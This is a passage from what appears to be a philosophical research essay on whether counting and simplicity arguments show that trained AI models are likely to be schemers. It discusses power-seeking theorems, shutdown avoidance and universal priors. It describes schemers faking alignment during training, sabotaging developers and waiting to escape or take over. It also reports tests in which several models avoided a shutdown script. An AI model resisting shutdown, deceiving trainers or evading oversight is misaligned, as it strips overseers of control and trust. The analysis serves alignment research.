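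He suggests that learning would be possible if we limited the ratio between the two parameters. But that ratio only fixes the initial chance of heads, so by his own theorem the limit is too weak. Limiting the *sum* of the parameters works. The parameters act like imaginary earlier flips, and if there are at most 10 of these, the chance of heads after the 1,000 real flips must be between 49.5 and 50.5 per cent, though it could have been almost anything before. Benavoli and Zaffalon (2011), in *A discussion on learning and prior ignorance for sets of priors*, prove more generally that, for a standard class of statistical models, a suitably limited set of priors can be close to ignorant and still support informative conclusions. Bradley, in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, also argues that inertia is no problem for a large class of imprecise credences.

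Vallinder considers other replies. We could discard any probability function that made the evidence too unlikely, but then the result could depend on the order of the evidence, and we might end up discarding every function. We could give each function a weight that can change. Or we could let people start from a narrower set without claiming that the evidence requires it. He sees promise in the last two.

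Each way of narrowing the set creates a problem for anyone who chose a wide set to avoid assumptions. *Evidentialism inertia and imprecise probability* describes a choice between giving too little weight to almost all types of evidence and abandoning the principle that beliefs should reflect only the evidence. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, adds that inertia could make a person's beliefs depend on whether she thought of a possibility before or after seeing the evidence. Someone who first heard of scheming after reading a training record might then hold different beliefs from someone who had considered it all along.

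None of the replies would help if schemers imitated aligned models perfectly. A better-chosen family can learn from the coin flips because some biases make them more likely than others do. But a training record that a schemer and an aligned model were equally likely to produce is not evidence for either, so by Result 7 every measure keeps its initial ratio of schemers to aligned goals. Discarding measures that made the record unlikely would not help either. One measure might put 90 per cent of its weight on compatible schemers and 10 per cent on compatible aligned goals, and another might do the reverse, but both would have made the record equally likely.

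### Krakovna and Kramar's theorem

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) combines the requirement that goals fit the training record with the swaps used in theorems about power. It models the agent and its reward functions as those theorems do, but training visits only some of the states. A reward function belongs to the *training-compatible goal set* if, in every visited state, the trained agent's action has the highest expected reward under that function.

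They illustrate the set with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. Functions that reward getting the coin and functions that reward reaching the end both fit the record, but an agent whose goal is to reach the end ignores a coin placed elsewhere.

The theorem concerns an agent in an unvisited state. One action leads to shutdown with certainty, and the others lead to further unvisited states. Some of these are *recurrent*, meaning that the agent can follow a policy that always brings it back to them. The agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once but can collect a recurrent state's reward repeatedly. Let V be the expected number of visits to a recurrent state, with later visits counting for less.

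Suppose the agent can enter a recurrent state at once and stay there, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. Then V is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. If shutdown is worth 8 and each step in the recurrent state is worth 0.5, shutting down earns 8 and staying earns 5, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, staying earns 80 and shutting down earns 0.5.

The swap works in general if V is above 1. If shutdown was optimal, its reward must have been larger than the recurrent state's, because the agent could have collected the recurrent state's reward more than once. After the swap, the recurrent state has the larger reward, and the agent can collect it repeatedly. For an impatient agent, V may not be above 1 for distant states. If the agent first reaches a state on the 30th step, V is only 0.47 with a discount factor of 0.9, but about 75 with a factor of 0.99.

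If n recurrent states satisfy the condition, there are n such swaps, each giving the large reward to a different state. Two different swaps therefore never turn reward functions that favour shutdown into the same function. By the counting argument for orbits, at least n members of each orbit avoid shutdown for every one that favours it. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that at least n/(n+1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

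With n = 9, the bound is 90 per cent. There are 3,628,800 ways to assign ten different rewards to the shutdown state and nine recurrent states, and shutdown can be optimal only in the 362,880 where the shutdown state gets the largest reward. The bound is exact if one reward is positive and the other nine are zero. It can also be far below the true figure. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and V is 10 for every recurrent state, shutdown is optimal only when its reward is at least ten times each of the others, which has a probability of one in ten billion.

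The theorem and the conclusion about trained agents rest on several assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal in training, which Krakovna and Kramar treat as a reward function, and acts optimally for it.
- Training draws this goal uniformly at random from the training-compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative. (If staying active were painful, collecting the same reward repeatedly would be a reason to shut down.)
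- The agent is patient enough for V to be above 1 in at least one recurrent state.
- The agent cannot get from the new state to any state that it visited in training.

The proof also requires that reward functions that fit the training record still fit it after the swaps. This does not follow in general from the fact that training never visits the states involved, although Krakovna and Kramar take it to. An untried action in a visited state might lead to one of the unvisited states. If a swap moves a large reward there, that action could become better than the recorded one, and the new reward function would no longer fit. So we must also assume that the agent could not have reached these states from the visited ones, or at least that the swaps would not have made reaching them worthwhile.

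### From a uniform draw to a family of measures

The uniform draw is stronger than the theorem needs.

**Result 9.** *Keep the other assumptions, and suppose that the n swaps leave a measure on the training-compatible goals unchanged. Then goals for which shutdown is optimal have at most 1/(n+1) of the weight.*

Each swap maps the goals that favour shutdown to a set of goals that avoid it and have the same total measure. The n resulting sets do not overlap, because a different recurrent state has the largest of the n + 1 rewards in each set. So the goals that avoid shutdown have at least n times the measure of those that favour it, as in Result 4. The bound therefore holds for a family of measures, including some that are far from uniform.

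Invariance also avoids a technical problem that Thorstad (2026) raises in a footnote to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. With infinitely many possible reward functions, it isn't obvious what "equally likely" means, so he suggests limiting and rounding the rewards to get a finite set. Approximate invariance still gives a weaker bound. If a swap shrinks the weight of a set by at most a factor of B, goals that favour shutdown have at most B/(n+B) of the weight, which is 25 per cent when n = 9 and B = 3.

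Thorstad mainly objects to treating all training-compatible goals as equally likely, and his objection also applies to exact invariance. He argues that adding bad options hardly makes a good choice less likely, as in his example of robbing an old lady. He also points out that neural networks learn features that carry over to new situations. A model that would not steal a garden snake probably would not steal an albino one, even if it had never encountered one, and a model that has learned to honour requests in general may honour a new request to shut down.

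This is a strong objection to invariance. The CoinRun example supports it, since an agent that reliably runs to the end of new levels has not learned arbitrary rewards for unvisited states. But the example also shows that the feature an agent carries over to new levels need not be the one its designers wanted. Thorstad accepts that training may provide too little experience of shutdown requests and catastrophic risks, but argues that the theorem gives no evidence of this.

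Some evidence comes from tests of whether models resist shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them part-way through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When a user prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models never resisted if they were told how to comply, or that a more capable system would replace them. A measure that was invariant under the swaps would give no reason to expect an explanation to have such large effects. However, these situations may have resembled the models' training more closely than the theorem allows.

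### Avoiding shutdown is not yet scheming

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) argues that, under nearly every definition of power-seeking, an AI system that seeks power will avoid shutdown. A system that does not resist shutdown has no need to deceive people to avoid it. But a system that resists is not necessarily a schemer. It may resist openly, either to finish a task or because it wrongly believes its designers would want it to continue. Carlsmith's definition also allows for a schemer that accepts its own shutdown so that other AIs can gain power.

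The example with nine recurrent states shows that the theorem does not compare S with A. Suppose the designers want the agent to end up in one of the nine. Under a measure that is invariant under the swaps and gives ties no weight, each of the ten states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the highest reward is eight times as likely to be in one of the other eight recurrent states as in the one the designers want. Misaligned goals therefore get more weight than aligned ones, but none of them needs to belong to a schemer. If the agent cannot reach the unvisited states from the visited ones, their rewards played no part in its good behaviour in training. Such an agent is more like a misgeneralised model than a schemer.

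To represent a schemer, we would have to connect the training states to later ones. Swapping the rewards of the later states could then change which training behaviour is optimal. The swapped goals would still fit the training record if good behaviour in training were the best route to *all* the later states, but this repeats the earlier assumption that scheming is a good strategy for almost any long-term goal.

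### When imitation is imperfect

We have so far treated fit with the record as all or nothing, so a single mistake could rule out the goal the model actually has. To allow for mistakes, we can give each goal a *likelihood*, the probability that a model with that goal would have produced the record.

**Result 10.** *Conditioning multiplies the ratio of S to A by the average likelihood of the scheming goals divided by the average likelihood of the aligned goals, where each average uses the weights in μ.*

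This is Bayes' theorem applied to two sets of goals. If every likelihood is 0 or 1, the averages equal the surviving shares in Result 7.

The *likelihood ratio* matters because scheming takes extra reasoning. Carlsmith describes a schemer working out that good performance will serve its goal, checking whether the time has come to escape or take over, and, for some schemers, undermining the developers while still under their control. In a rough calculation, he imagines a network that can perform up to 10,000 steps of reasoning in sequence for each input. If deciding to game the training takes ten of them, it uses about 0.1 per cent of the available computation. He doesn't say how much that would reduce the reward, and it might not reduce it at all on a task that leaves computation to spare.

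Suppose an aligned model succeeds at 99.9 per cent of tasks and a schemer at 99.8 per cent, with each task independent of the others. Suppose also that schemers start with 1,000 times the weight of aligned goals. Each success multiplies that ratio by 0.998/0.999, which reduces it slightly, but each failure doubles it, because schemers fail twice as often.

| Failures in 10,000 tasks | Schemers to aligned goals afterwards |
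|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 22 |
| 10 (the average for an aligned model) | 46 to 1 |
| 20 (the average for a schemer) | 48,000 to 1 |

Even if scheming slightly worsens performance, whether the training record is evidence against scheming therefore depends on how the model performed. If a model fails at the average rate for an aligned model, it takes about 22,000 tasks to cancel the schemers' initial lead of 1,000 to 1, and about 226,000 to cancel Carlsmith's invented lead of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1.

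These figures treat the record as evidence about a fixed goal, but SGD also keeps adjusting the model towards whatever scores better. If scheming consistently lowers the score, training could therefore do more to prevent it than the figures suggest. Carlsmith treats it as a separate possibility that SGD favours quick reasoning for reasons unrelated to reward. If it does, that preference belongs in the starting measure, because the record would not show it.

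Developers may be able to make scheming hurt a model's performance more. Carlsmith suggests putting models under time pressure, making them plan in writing that people can read, and setting traps that are hard to distinguish from real opportunities to escape. Active sabotage should hurt a schemer's performance more than waiting does, since the schemer has to carry out the sabotage and hide it. But a schemer can decline to sabotage anything, and a model with a memory might work out once that it should perform well and then reuse the conclusion. If this reduced the gap in success rates to a hundredth of that in the example, cancelling a lead of 1,000 to 1 would take about 140 million tasks instead of 22,000.

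## Weighting goals by simplicity

If schemers imitate aligned models well, the training record barely changes the ratio of S to A, so the comparison depends on the starting measure. A popular proposal is a *simplicity weighting*, which gives more weight to goals with a smaller K(g), the length in bits of the shortest description of a goal g in some chosen language. Unlike equal weights, it can cover infinitely many goals, because the weights can shrink fast enough to have a finite sum.

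### Coin flips fed to a machine

A *universal machine* is a computer that can run any program, and choosing one fixes the language in which we measure description length. Suppose we give the machine a series of fair coin flips, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, to read as the description of a goal. Suppose also that no complete description is the start of a longer one, so the machine can detect where each one ends. A given description of n bits then comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ. A goal's weight is the sum of the probabilities of its descriptions. If the only description of "as many paperclips as possible" is 110, that goal has a weight of 1/8. A goal g has a weight of at least 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵍ⁾, where K(g) is the length in bits of its shortest description.

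Nothing in this procedure mentions simplicity. Short descriptions get more weight because fewer flips have to come out a particular way.

Ray Solomonoff proposed measures of this kind in 1964 as a way to predict sequences of bits, and computer scientists call them *universal priors*. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) sets out the rigorous version that Levin developed in the early 1970s. A sequence's weight is the probability that random input makes the machine print something that begins with that sequence. Some inputs make the machine print a sequence and then nothing more, so the weights of the sequence's two continuations can add up to less than its own weight. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) describes a standard way to rescale the weights into ordinary probabilities. The missing weight does not affect a comparison between S and A, because inputs that describe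 no goal belong to neither set.

### Hubinger's version of the counting argument

Evan Hubinger used this measure, which gives an n-bit program a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, to defend counting arguments in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. He first argued that it does not predict that networks will only memorise their training data. Suppose one program captures the pattern in the data in n bits, while others use 2n bits to memorise the examples and m more to fix their answers to everything else. There are 2ᵐ of these memorising programs, but each weighs only 2⁻⁽²ⁿ⁺ᵐ⁾, so together they weigh 2⁻²ⁿ, less than the 2⁻ⁿ of the first program.

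Hubinger then applied the same reasoning to scheming. He assumed that all the models share a world model and a search procedure, so they differ only in their goals. The simplest aligned goal takes *a* bits to specify. Specifying that a goal is long-term takes *l* bits, and specifying which long-term goal it is takes *b* more. For the sake of argument, he assumed that the aligned goal is shorter than any single scheming goal but longer than the part that scheming goals share, so *l* < *a* < *l* + *b*.

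If a = 10, l = 8 and b = 12, there are 2¹², or 4,096, scheming goals, each with a description of l + b = 20 bits and so a weight of 2⁻²⁰. Their total weight is 2⁻⁸. The aligned goal has a 10-bit description and a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, so the scheming goals together outweigh it by 4 to 1, even though each takes twice as many bits to describe. In general the ratio is 2ᵃ⁻ˡ, which doesn't depend on b.

This assumes that every way of filling in the last b bits gives a goal that makes scheming worthwhile. If only some do, the schemers' lead shrinks in proportion, and in this example they stay ahead as long as more than a quarter do. Another commenter pointed out, and Hubinger agreed, that he had allowed for only one goal that scores well without being long-term, when a world model might represent many things that correlate closely with reward. The extra goals affect the comparison between schemers and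 non-schemers in general more than the comparison between schemers and aligned goals, since most of them would not be what the designers intended.

### Whether the coin flips express indifference

Hubinger described his measure as indifferent across all infinite bit strings. Belrose called this a misnomer, because no probability measure can give every infinite string an equal share. He added that giving exponentially more weight to shorter programs is a substantive assumption about what is likely. Hubinger answered that the indifference applies to each new bit the machine reads, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the preference for short programs follows from this. Belrose knew the derivation but still did not think the result should be called an indifference prior, since requiring programs to halt introduces a strong bias towards short ones. He allowed that this might be a dispute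 about terminology.

The measure is uniform over the machine's input strings but far from uniform over the goals the machine outputs. Fair coin flips give every infinite input string the same probability, zero, but so do many other measures, so this property alone does not make a measure uniform.

The rest of the dispute is about where the substantive assumption enters, and a theorem that Sterkenburg presents helps to locate it. We could replace the fair coin with any computable source of bits that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability, such as a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time. Varying the machine would still give exactly the same class of universal priors. So if one machine produces a prior from the fair coin, some other machine produces the same prior from the biased coin. The weights therefore depend much more on the choice of machine than on indifference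 between heads and tails.

This supports Belrose on the substance. Hubinger had acknowledged in the same comment that the choice of machine is an open question, and suggested choosing one whose prior generalises as well as machine learning does. Belrose saw no reason why conclusions about such machines would apply to neural networks. If the universal prior did favour scheming, Belrose would take that as a reason not to use it as a model of machine learning. Hubinger said he had used the universal prior only to expose a mistake about counting, and that it was not his real reason for expecting deception. He would rather count settings of a network's parameters, but doesn't think anyone understands them well enough yet.

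### Three meanings of "simple"

Carlsmith distinguishes several senses in which a model or a goal can be simple. One is how long the code would be if we rewrote what the network does in a language such as Python. K(g) is a measure of this kind. Another is the number of parameters the network uses. He prefers the parameter count because it avoids an arbitrary choice of programming language and concerns a resource that SGD has to allocate.

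Sometimes "simple" just means "probable", which Carlsmith calls *trivial simplicity*. If each of a thousand people in a town is equally likely to be the murderer, it takes less evidence to establish that the murderer is a man than that he is a man with brown hair and a dog. Calling the first hypothesis simpler for that reason only means that it is more likely. In this sense, "schemers are simpler, so they have more weight" is circular, and as a restriction on measures it fails the test of neutral wording.

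The circularity is easy to miss because of a correspondence between codes and probabilities that Sterkenburg emphasises. For any probability distribution over a list of goals, we can construct a code that describes a goal with probability p in about log₂(1/p) bits. If a distribution gives some aligned goal 99 per cent of the weight, there is a code that describes that goal in one bit. Every such distribution is therefore roughly a simplicity weighting in some code, so weighting goals by simplicity excludes almost nothing until someone fixes the language for reasons unrelated to S and A.

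We also have to distinguish the simplicity of a set from the simplicity of its members. In Hubinger's argument, 8 bits are enough to specify the set of scheming goals, but specifying any one of those goals takes at least 20. Carlsmith warns that people who call scheming goals simple sometimes mean only that training can easily reach the set, and that claim restates the counting argument.

Even with a clear definition, we need a reason to think that training tends to produce simpler goals, meaning goals with short descriptions. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, but goals are neither true nor false, so that objection doesn't address them. Carlsmith finds one reason plausible: a model that uses fewer parameters for its algorithm can use the rest to get more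 reward. Researchers have also measured which functions networks tend to learn.

The success of simplicity in prediction gives less support for weighting goals by simplicity. Carlsmith notes that if SGD favours simple patterns because patterns in the world are simple, this explanation does not readily extend to goals, since there are no true goals for a model to match. Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains why universal priors predict well. These priors are provably reliable because they give some weight to every computable way of generating the data, and we can describe the same priors without mentioning short programs.

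### How far a change of language can move the ratio

Any two universal machines of the kind used for universal priors can simulate each other, given a fixed set of instructions at the start of the input. If those instructions take at most c bits in either direction, the length of any goal's shortest description differs by at most c bits between the two machines' languages. This is the *invariance theorem*, and people often cite it as a reason not to worry about the choice of language.

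**Result 11.** *If two languages can translate each other at a cost of at most c bits, then under the weights 2⁻ᴷ, switching between them changes the ratio of S to A by a factor of at most 2²ᶜ.*

Adding c bits to a goal's description divides the goal's weight by 2ᶜ, so the switch multiplies or divides each goal's weight by at most 2ᶜ. At worst, it divides the weight of every scheming goal by 2ᶜ and multiplies the weight of every aligned goal by 2ᶜ. For example, if c is 10, a scheming goal might go from 20 bits to 30 while an aligned goal goes from 30 to 20. The scheming goal had 1,024 times the weight of the aligned goal before the switch and has 1/1,024 of it afterward, so the ratio changes by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million.

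A translation overhead of 50 bits, about six characters of text, could thus cancel Carlsmith's hypothetical lead of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. In the example where schemers lead by 4 to 1, one bit is enough, because the two sides would tie if each scheming goal took 21 bits instead of 20 and the aligned goal took 9 instead of 10.

The constant c becomes unimportant for long sequences because, as Sterkenburg explains, the description lengths per bit of data on two fixed machines converge as the sequence gets longer. But for a fixed sequence, we can choose two machines that make the difference in description length as large as we like. A goal is more like the fixed sequence, because its description doesn't keep growing.

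Neth illustrates the problem using "grue", the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word for things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. In an ordinary language, "all emeralds are green" is the shorter hypothesis, but it might be the longer one in a language where "grue" is a basic word. Similarly, a string of zeros is simpler on a "natural" machine than ten zeros followed by ones, but more complex on a "gruesome" one.

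Scheming raises a similar difficulty. A schemer's behaviour looks grue-like, because it follows one pattern in training and another once it can safely defect, but its goal, such as making paperclips, is the same throughout. Belrose and Pope offered a parody argument that simplicity predicts overfitting, since a network could fit its training data and then compute something trivial on all other inputs. Carlsmith replied in the comments that switching to a very different function outside the training data doesn't seem simple. He also denied that a schemer makes such a switch, because it pursues the same goal in both settings. His two answers are consistent, but the second relies on measuring simplicity in a language for describing goals.

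Which time horizon is simpler to specify also depends on the language. "Gold coins" with no time limit may be shorter than "gold coins before the episode ends", but in a language where every goal expires with the episode unless stated otherwise, the version with no time limit would be longer.

Neth grants that different universal priors almost surely converge to the same predictions with unlimited data, so their defenders can reply that the choice of language matters less as evidence accumulates. But the convergence theorem does not limit how much the priors disagree after finite data, and as long as schemers and aligned models behave alike, evidence does not change the ratio between them under any language (Result 7). Universal priors are also not computable, and Neth shows that two computable approximations may never converge, however much data they share.

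### Rigging the machine

The freedom to choose a language is fatal to robust dominance if we admit every universal machine.

**Result 12.** *If M contains the universal prior of every universal machine and there is at least one aligned goal, schemers do not robustly dominate aligned goals.*

Given any universal machine U and an aligned goal a, we can prove this by building a new machine that first reads one bit. If the bit is 0, the machine prints a and stops. If the bit is 1, it passes the rest of the input to U. The new machine is universal because it can run every program that U can, with one extra bit at the start. Half of all inputs start with 0, so a has a weight of at least 1/2. Schemers therefore have a total weight of at most 1/2, and dominance fails.

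The same trick works for a schemer's goal. If the machine prints "as many paperclips as possible over all time" on input 0, schemers have at least half the weight. So if any scheming goal is possible, aligned goals do not robustly dominate either.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that badly chosen priors have a similar effect on AIXI, an idealised agent that plans with a universal prior. For any computable policy, some "dogmatic" prior makes AIXI follow that policy as long as the policy's expected future reward does not get too close to zero. If AIXI has a finite lifetime, an "indifference" prior makes all its actions equally good. Whether an agent counts as intelligent on a standard theoretical measure can also depend on the choice of universal Turing machine.

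Most people would call the rigged machine unnatural, but there is no agreed formal definition of a "natural" machine. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), which defends universal priors, identifies this as the major problem. The rigged machine is still suspicious because it moves the information about the favoured goal from the description into the language. If a takes 1,000 bits to describe on U, then U needs roughly 1,000 bits of instructions to imitate the rigged machine, because those instructions have to include a.

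This suggests admitting only languages within c bits of some reference language. By Result 11, schemers then robustly dominate if they outweigh aligned goals by more than 2²ᶜ to 1 in the reference language. The limit on c needs the same kind of defence as the weight bound B. Someone has to choose both the reference language and c without considering which choice helps schemers.

### Every weighting that favours short descriptions

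Even if we settle on one language, we may still not know how much training favours short descriptions. We could then admit every measure that depends only on K(g) and never gives a longer description more weight than a shorter one. This includes 2⁻ᴷ, much steeper weightings such as 4⁻ᴷ, and measures that give equal weight to all goals up to some length. We derive the next result here rather than taking it from the literature on scheming.

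**Result 13.** *Fix a language. Let M contain every measure with a finite total under which a goal's weight depends only on K(g) and never rises with it, and which gives some weight to S or A. Schemers robustly dominate aligned goals exactly when, for every length L at which a scheming or aligned goal appears, more scheming goals than aligned goals have descriptions of at most L bits.*

The proof treats each measure as a stack of layers:

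- The layer for length L gives the same weight to every goal of at most L bits, namely the difference between the weight of an L-bit goal and that of an (L + 1)-bit goal. This is never negative, since weight never rises with length.
- A goal of k bits belongs to the layers for k, k + 1, k + 2 and so on, and these layers add up to its full weight. (If there is a longest description, we treat the weight beyond it as zero.)
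- If the condition holds, every layer that includes any scheming or aligned goals includes more scheming ones, so it adds at least as much to μ(S) as to μ(A), and strictly more if its weight is positive.
- At least one of these layers has positive weight, because the measure gives some weight to S or A. So μ(S) > μ(A).

If the condition fails, some scheming or aligned goal has a length of L bits such that at most half of the scheming and aligned goals of up to L bits are scheming. The measure that gives weight 1 to each goal of at most L bits and weight 0 to longer goals is in M, and schemers do not outnumber aligned goals under it.

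For example, suppose two scheming goals have 8 bits, one scheming and two aligned goals have 10 bits, and five scheming and three aligned goals have 12 bits. The running totals of scheming to aligned goals are 2 to 0, 3 to 2 and 8 to 5, so schemers robustly dominate, even though most of the 10-bit goals are aligned. With one fewer 8-bit scheming goal, the totals would be 1 to 0, 2 to 2 and 7 to 5, and schemers would no longer robustly dominate because of the tie at 10 bits.

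The condition requires schemers to outnumber aligned goals at the shortest description length where either kind appears. If the simplest aligned goal has a shorter description than every scheming goal, no number of scheming goals is enough, because a measure could put all its weight on that aligned goal.

Hubinger's counting argument therefore cannot establish robust dominance on this family if a is less than l + b, which makes the simplest aligned goal shorter than every scheming one. Hubinger thinks the opposite is probably true, but then the case for dominance depends on that claim about which goals are shortest, and a large number of longer scheming goals cannot make up for it if it is false.

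The family does quite well on neutral wording, since we can state it without mentioning S or A. It has some independent support if training favours simple goals, but giving equal weight to all goals of the same length is a further assumption. It does less well on redescription, because the result depends on the language and can change when we split a goal into variants. Suppose the only scheming goal takes 9 bits and the only aligned goal takes 10. Schemers do not robustly dominate, because the count of goals up to 10 bits is 1 to 1. If we split the scheming goal into two 10-bit variants, one for red staples and one for blue, the count becomes 2 to 1 and schemers robustly dominate.

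### Four thousand long goals against one short one

In the earlier example, with one aligned goal of 10 bits and 2¹² scheming goals of 20 bits, the comparison depends strongly on how steeply weight falls with complexity. If a goal of K bits has weight r⁻ᴷ, each additional bit divides the weight by r, and the schemers together have 2¹²/r¹⁰ times the weight of the aligned goal.

| Factor r by which each extra bit divides the weight | Schemers to aligned goals |
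|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 4,096 to 1 |
| 1.5 | 71 to 1 |
| 2 | 4 to 1 |
| 2.3 | about even |
| 3 | 1 to 14 |
| 4 | 1 to 256 |

The two sides tie when r¹⁰ equals 2¹², which is at r = 2¹·², or about 2.3. Someone who is sure that training favours simpler goals still cannot tell which side is ahead without knowing whether an extra bit halves or quarters a goal's weight. The example also leaves out the extra reasoning a schemer has to do. Carlsmith points out that this reasoning might need additional parameters, in which case all schemers would have longer descriptions than their goals alone suggest. With r = 2, two extra bits would produce a tie and three would put the aligned goal ahead.

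We single out r = 2 because it preserves total weight when we split a goal into two variants that each need one more bit. A K-bit goal has weight 2⁻ᴷ, and its two variants have a combined weight of 2 × 2⁻⁽ᴷ⁺¹⁾, which is also 2⁻ᴷ. Splitting "staples" into red and blue staples therefore leaves the ratio of S to A unchanged, which solves a problem with the weight bound. The same split halves the weight if r = 4 and doubles it if all goals have equal weight.

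But even if we prefer r = 2, we still have to choose how to measure length. Suppose we use a language that writes every bit twice. A 10-bit description now takes 20 bits, so weights of 2⁻ᴷ in the new language equal 4⁻ᴷ in the old one, and the aligned goal leads by 256 to 1. The new language can still describe everything, but there is no fixed limit on how many bits translating into it can add. Result 13 gives the same answer in both languages, because writing each bit twice leaves the goals in the same order. It is robust in this way because it allows every steepness, which is also why its condition on the simplest goals is so demanding.

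### Pointing at concepts the model already has

These lengths are made up. To estimate real ones, Carlsmith first estimates how many parameters a network uses to represent a concept such as honesty. He assumes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 per cent of them to represent such concepts and represents at least 10,000 concepts, which gives an average of at most a million parameters per concept. If the simplest scheming goal needed only one parameter, having that goal instead of honesty would save less than a millionth of the model's parameters.

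Even that overstates the saving, because a schemer has to understand honesty, helpfulness and reward to imitate an aligned model. The comparison should therefore count only the extra parameters needed to pursue a concept that is already in the world model. Hubinger describes making a model pursue such a concept as giving it a *pointer*, an instruction such as "go for that". Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may take more parameters to represent, but once a model understands both, it is not obvious why aiming at wabi-sabi should take more than aiming at pleasure.

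Pointers could still differ in length. Carlsmith imagines a database in which pleasure is the 15th concept and wabi-sabi the 125,355th. The first location takes 4 bits to write and the second takes 17. If the specified goal were at location 12,634 and some scheming goals were among the first hundred, a scheming goal would be simpler to point at. He thinks this is probably the best form of the simplicity argument, because SGD can select whichever long-term goal is easiest to point at if the model is a schemer, but has fewer options for other kinds of model. In terms of Result 13, the running count of schemers would have to stay above that of aligned goals as we count from the shortest pointers to the longest.

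Carlsmith then estimates the largest advantage that simplicity could give scheming goals. Suppose the world model contains 2⁵⁰ concepts that could become goals. Each can have its own 50-bit string, so a reasonably efficient code needs at most 50 bits per concept on average. If the simplest non-scheming goal has a pointer of average length and each bit takes one parameter, pointing at that goal takes at most about 50 more parameters than pointing at the simplest scheming goal. That is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. Carlsmith expects the details to be tricky and does not work them out.

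Whether a 50-parameter advantage is small depends on how much each parameter affects the weight. Under weights of 2⁻ᴷ, a difference of 50 bits is a factor of 2⁵⁰, about a quadrillion. If saving one parameter made a goal 1 per cent likelier, saving 50 would give a factor of only 1.6; at 10 per cent each, the factor would be 117. Carlsmith expects SGD to favour simplicity because spare parameters can be used to earn reward elsewhere, and 50 spare parameters out of a trillion would presumably add very little reward. On that reasoning, he is right to call the advantage small. He does not assume, as he takes Hubinger to do, that SGD selects models in proportion to their simplicity.

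If all the pointers had the same length, simplicity would favor neither side. Every measure in Result 13 would give all goals equal weight, so the comparison would again depend only on how many goals each side has.

A shared world model might also reduce the dependence on language. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, we can largely avoid arbitrary predictions about short sequences by prefixing them with a lot of prior knowledge. Similarly, two languages with access to the same detailed world model can refer to its concepts instead of defining them. But a rigged machine can have that world model and still print a favoured goal on input 0, so a shared world model helps only if we have excluded such machines.

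### Hydrogen and gold coins

The assumption that scheming goals are simpler also affects which goals schemers would have. According to Carlsmith, if SGD selects very strongly for simple goals and its path through training does not matter, we should expect a schemer with an extremely simple long-term goal. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest such goal, a model trained only to collect gold coins might end up wanting hydrogen, although hydrogen played no part in its training. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions. Most accounts of scheming involve goals with some connection to training, such as getting gold things over all time.

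Selection this strong could also discourage scheming. Carlsmith notes that if SGD keeps simplifying goals even after a model begins to game its training, a model whose goal could still be simpler should expect to lose that goal anyway. It would have less reason to scheme, so its goal might not belong in S. That could leave only a few of the simplest goals in S, whereas the counting argument relied on there being many.

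A defender can avoid the hydrogen prediction by supposing that whatever was salient in training is also simple for the model to pursue. People find "threat" a simpler concept than "hydrogen", presumably because threats mattered more in human evolution. But Carlsmith points out that the specified goal and reward on the episode are especially salient in training, so they should become simpler too. A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* also saw no reason why, in a world model shaped by training, close proxies for reward should be more complex than a goal of predicting text.

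Suppose one aligned goal and 4,096 scheming goals all start with 20-bit descriptions, and salience shortens the descriptions of the aligned goal and three of the scheming goals to 12 bits. Under weights of 2⁻ᴷ, the schemers' lead falls from 4,096:1 to about 19:1. Schemers still robustly dominate on the family in Result 13, but only because three of the four shortest goals are scheming. If salience had shortened only the aligned goal's description, schemers would lead by 16:1 under 2⁻ᴷ but trail by 16:1 under 4⁻ᴷ.

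## Tying the measure to how networks are trained

Whether four thousand long scheming goals outweigh one short aligned goal depends on how steeply training favours short descriptions, and we can't determine that by choosing a language for describing goals. We could instead admit only measures that agree with what researchers know about training. This restriction has the best claim to independent support, because people have the same reason to accept it whether or not they believe that schemers outnumber aligned goals. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* similarly argues that a counting argument should have less influence the further it is from how developers train AI systems.

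The restriction could change the comparison enormously. The commenter on that post put the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹, but guessed about 20 per cent for one built from a network already trained on data, and perhaps 50 per cent after further training. The numbers were only illustrations, but the three estimates are consistent with each other.

### From random parameters to a goal

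A measure that agreed completely with training would give each goal the probability that training produces it. Computing that probability means tracing how developers draw a network's initial parameters at random, how gradient descent changes them, how the trained parameters determine a function from inputs to outputs, and how an observer attributes a goal to a model that computes this function.

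Developers choose the distribution that a network's initial parameters are drawn from, so we know it exactly. This solves the cube factory puzzle for parameters, because we don't have to decide whether to spread probability evenly over a quantity or over its square.

The later steps are harder. We can run gradient descent from any starting point, but each run gives only one sample, and no theory predicts the result for a large network. The trained parameters determine the function, but nobody can check its output on every input. Many parameter settings also compute the same function.

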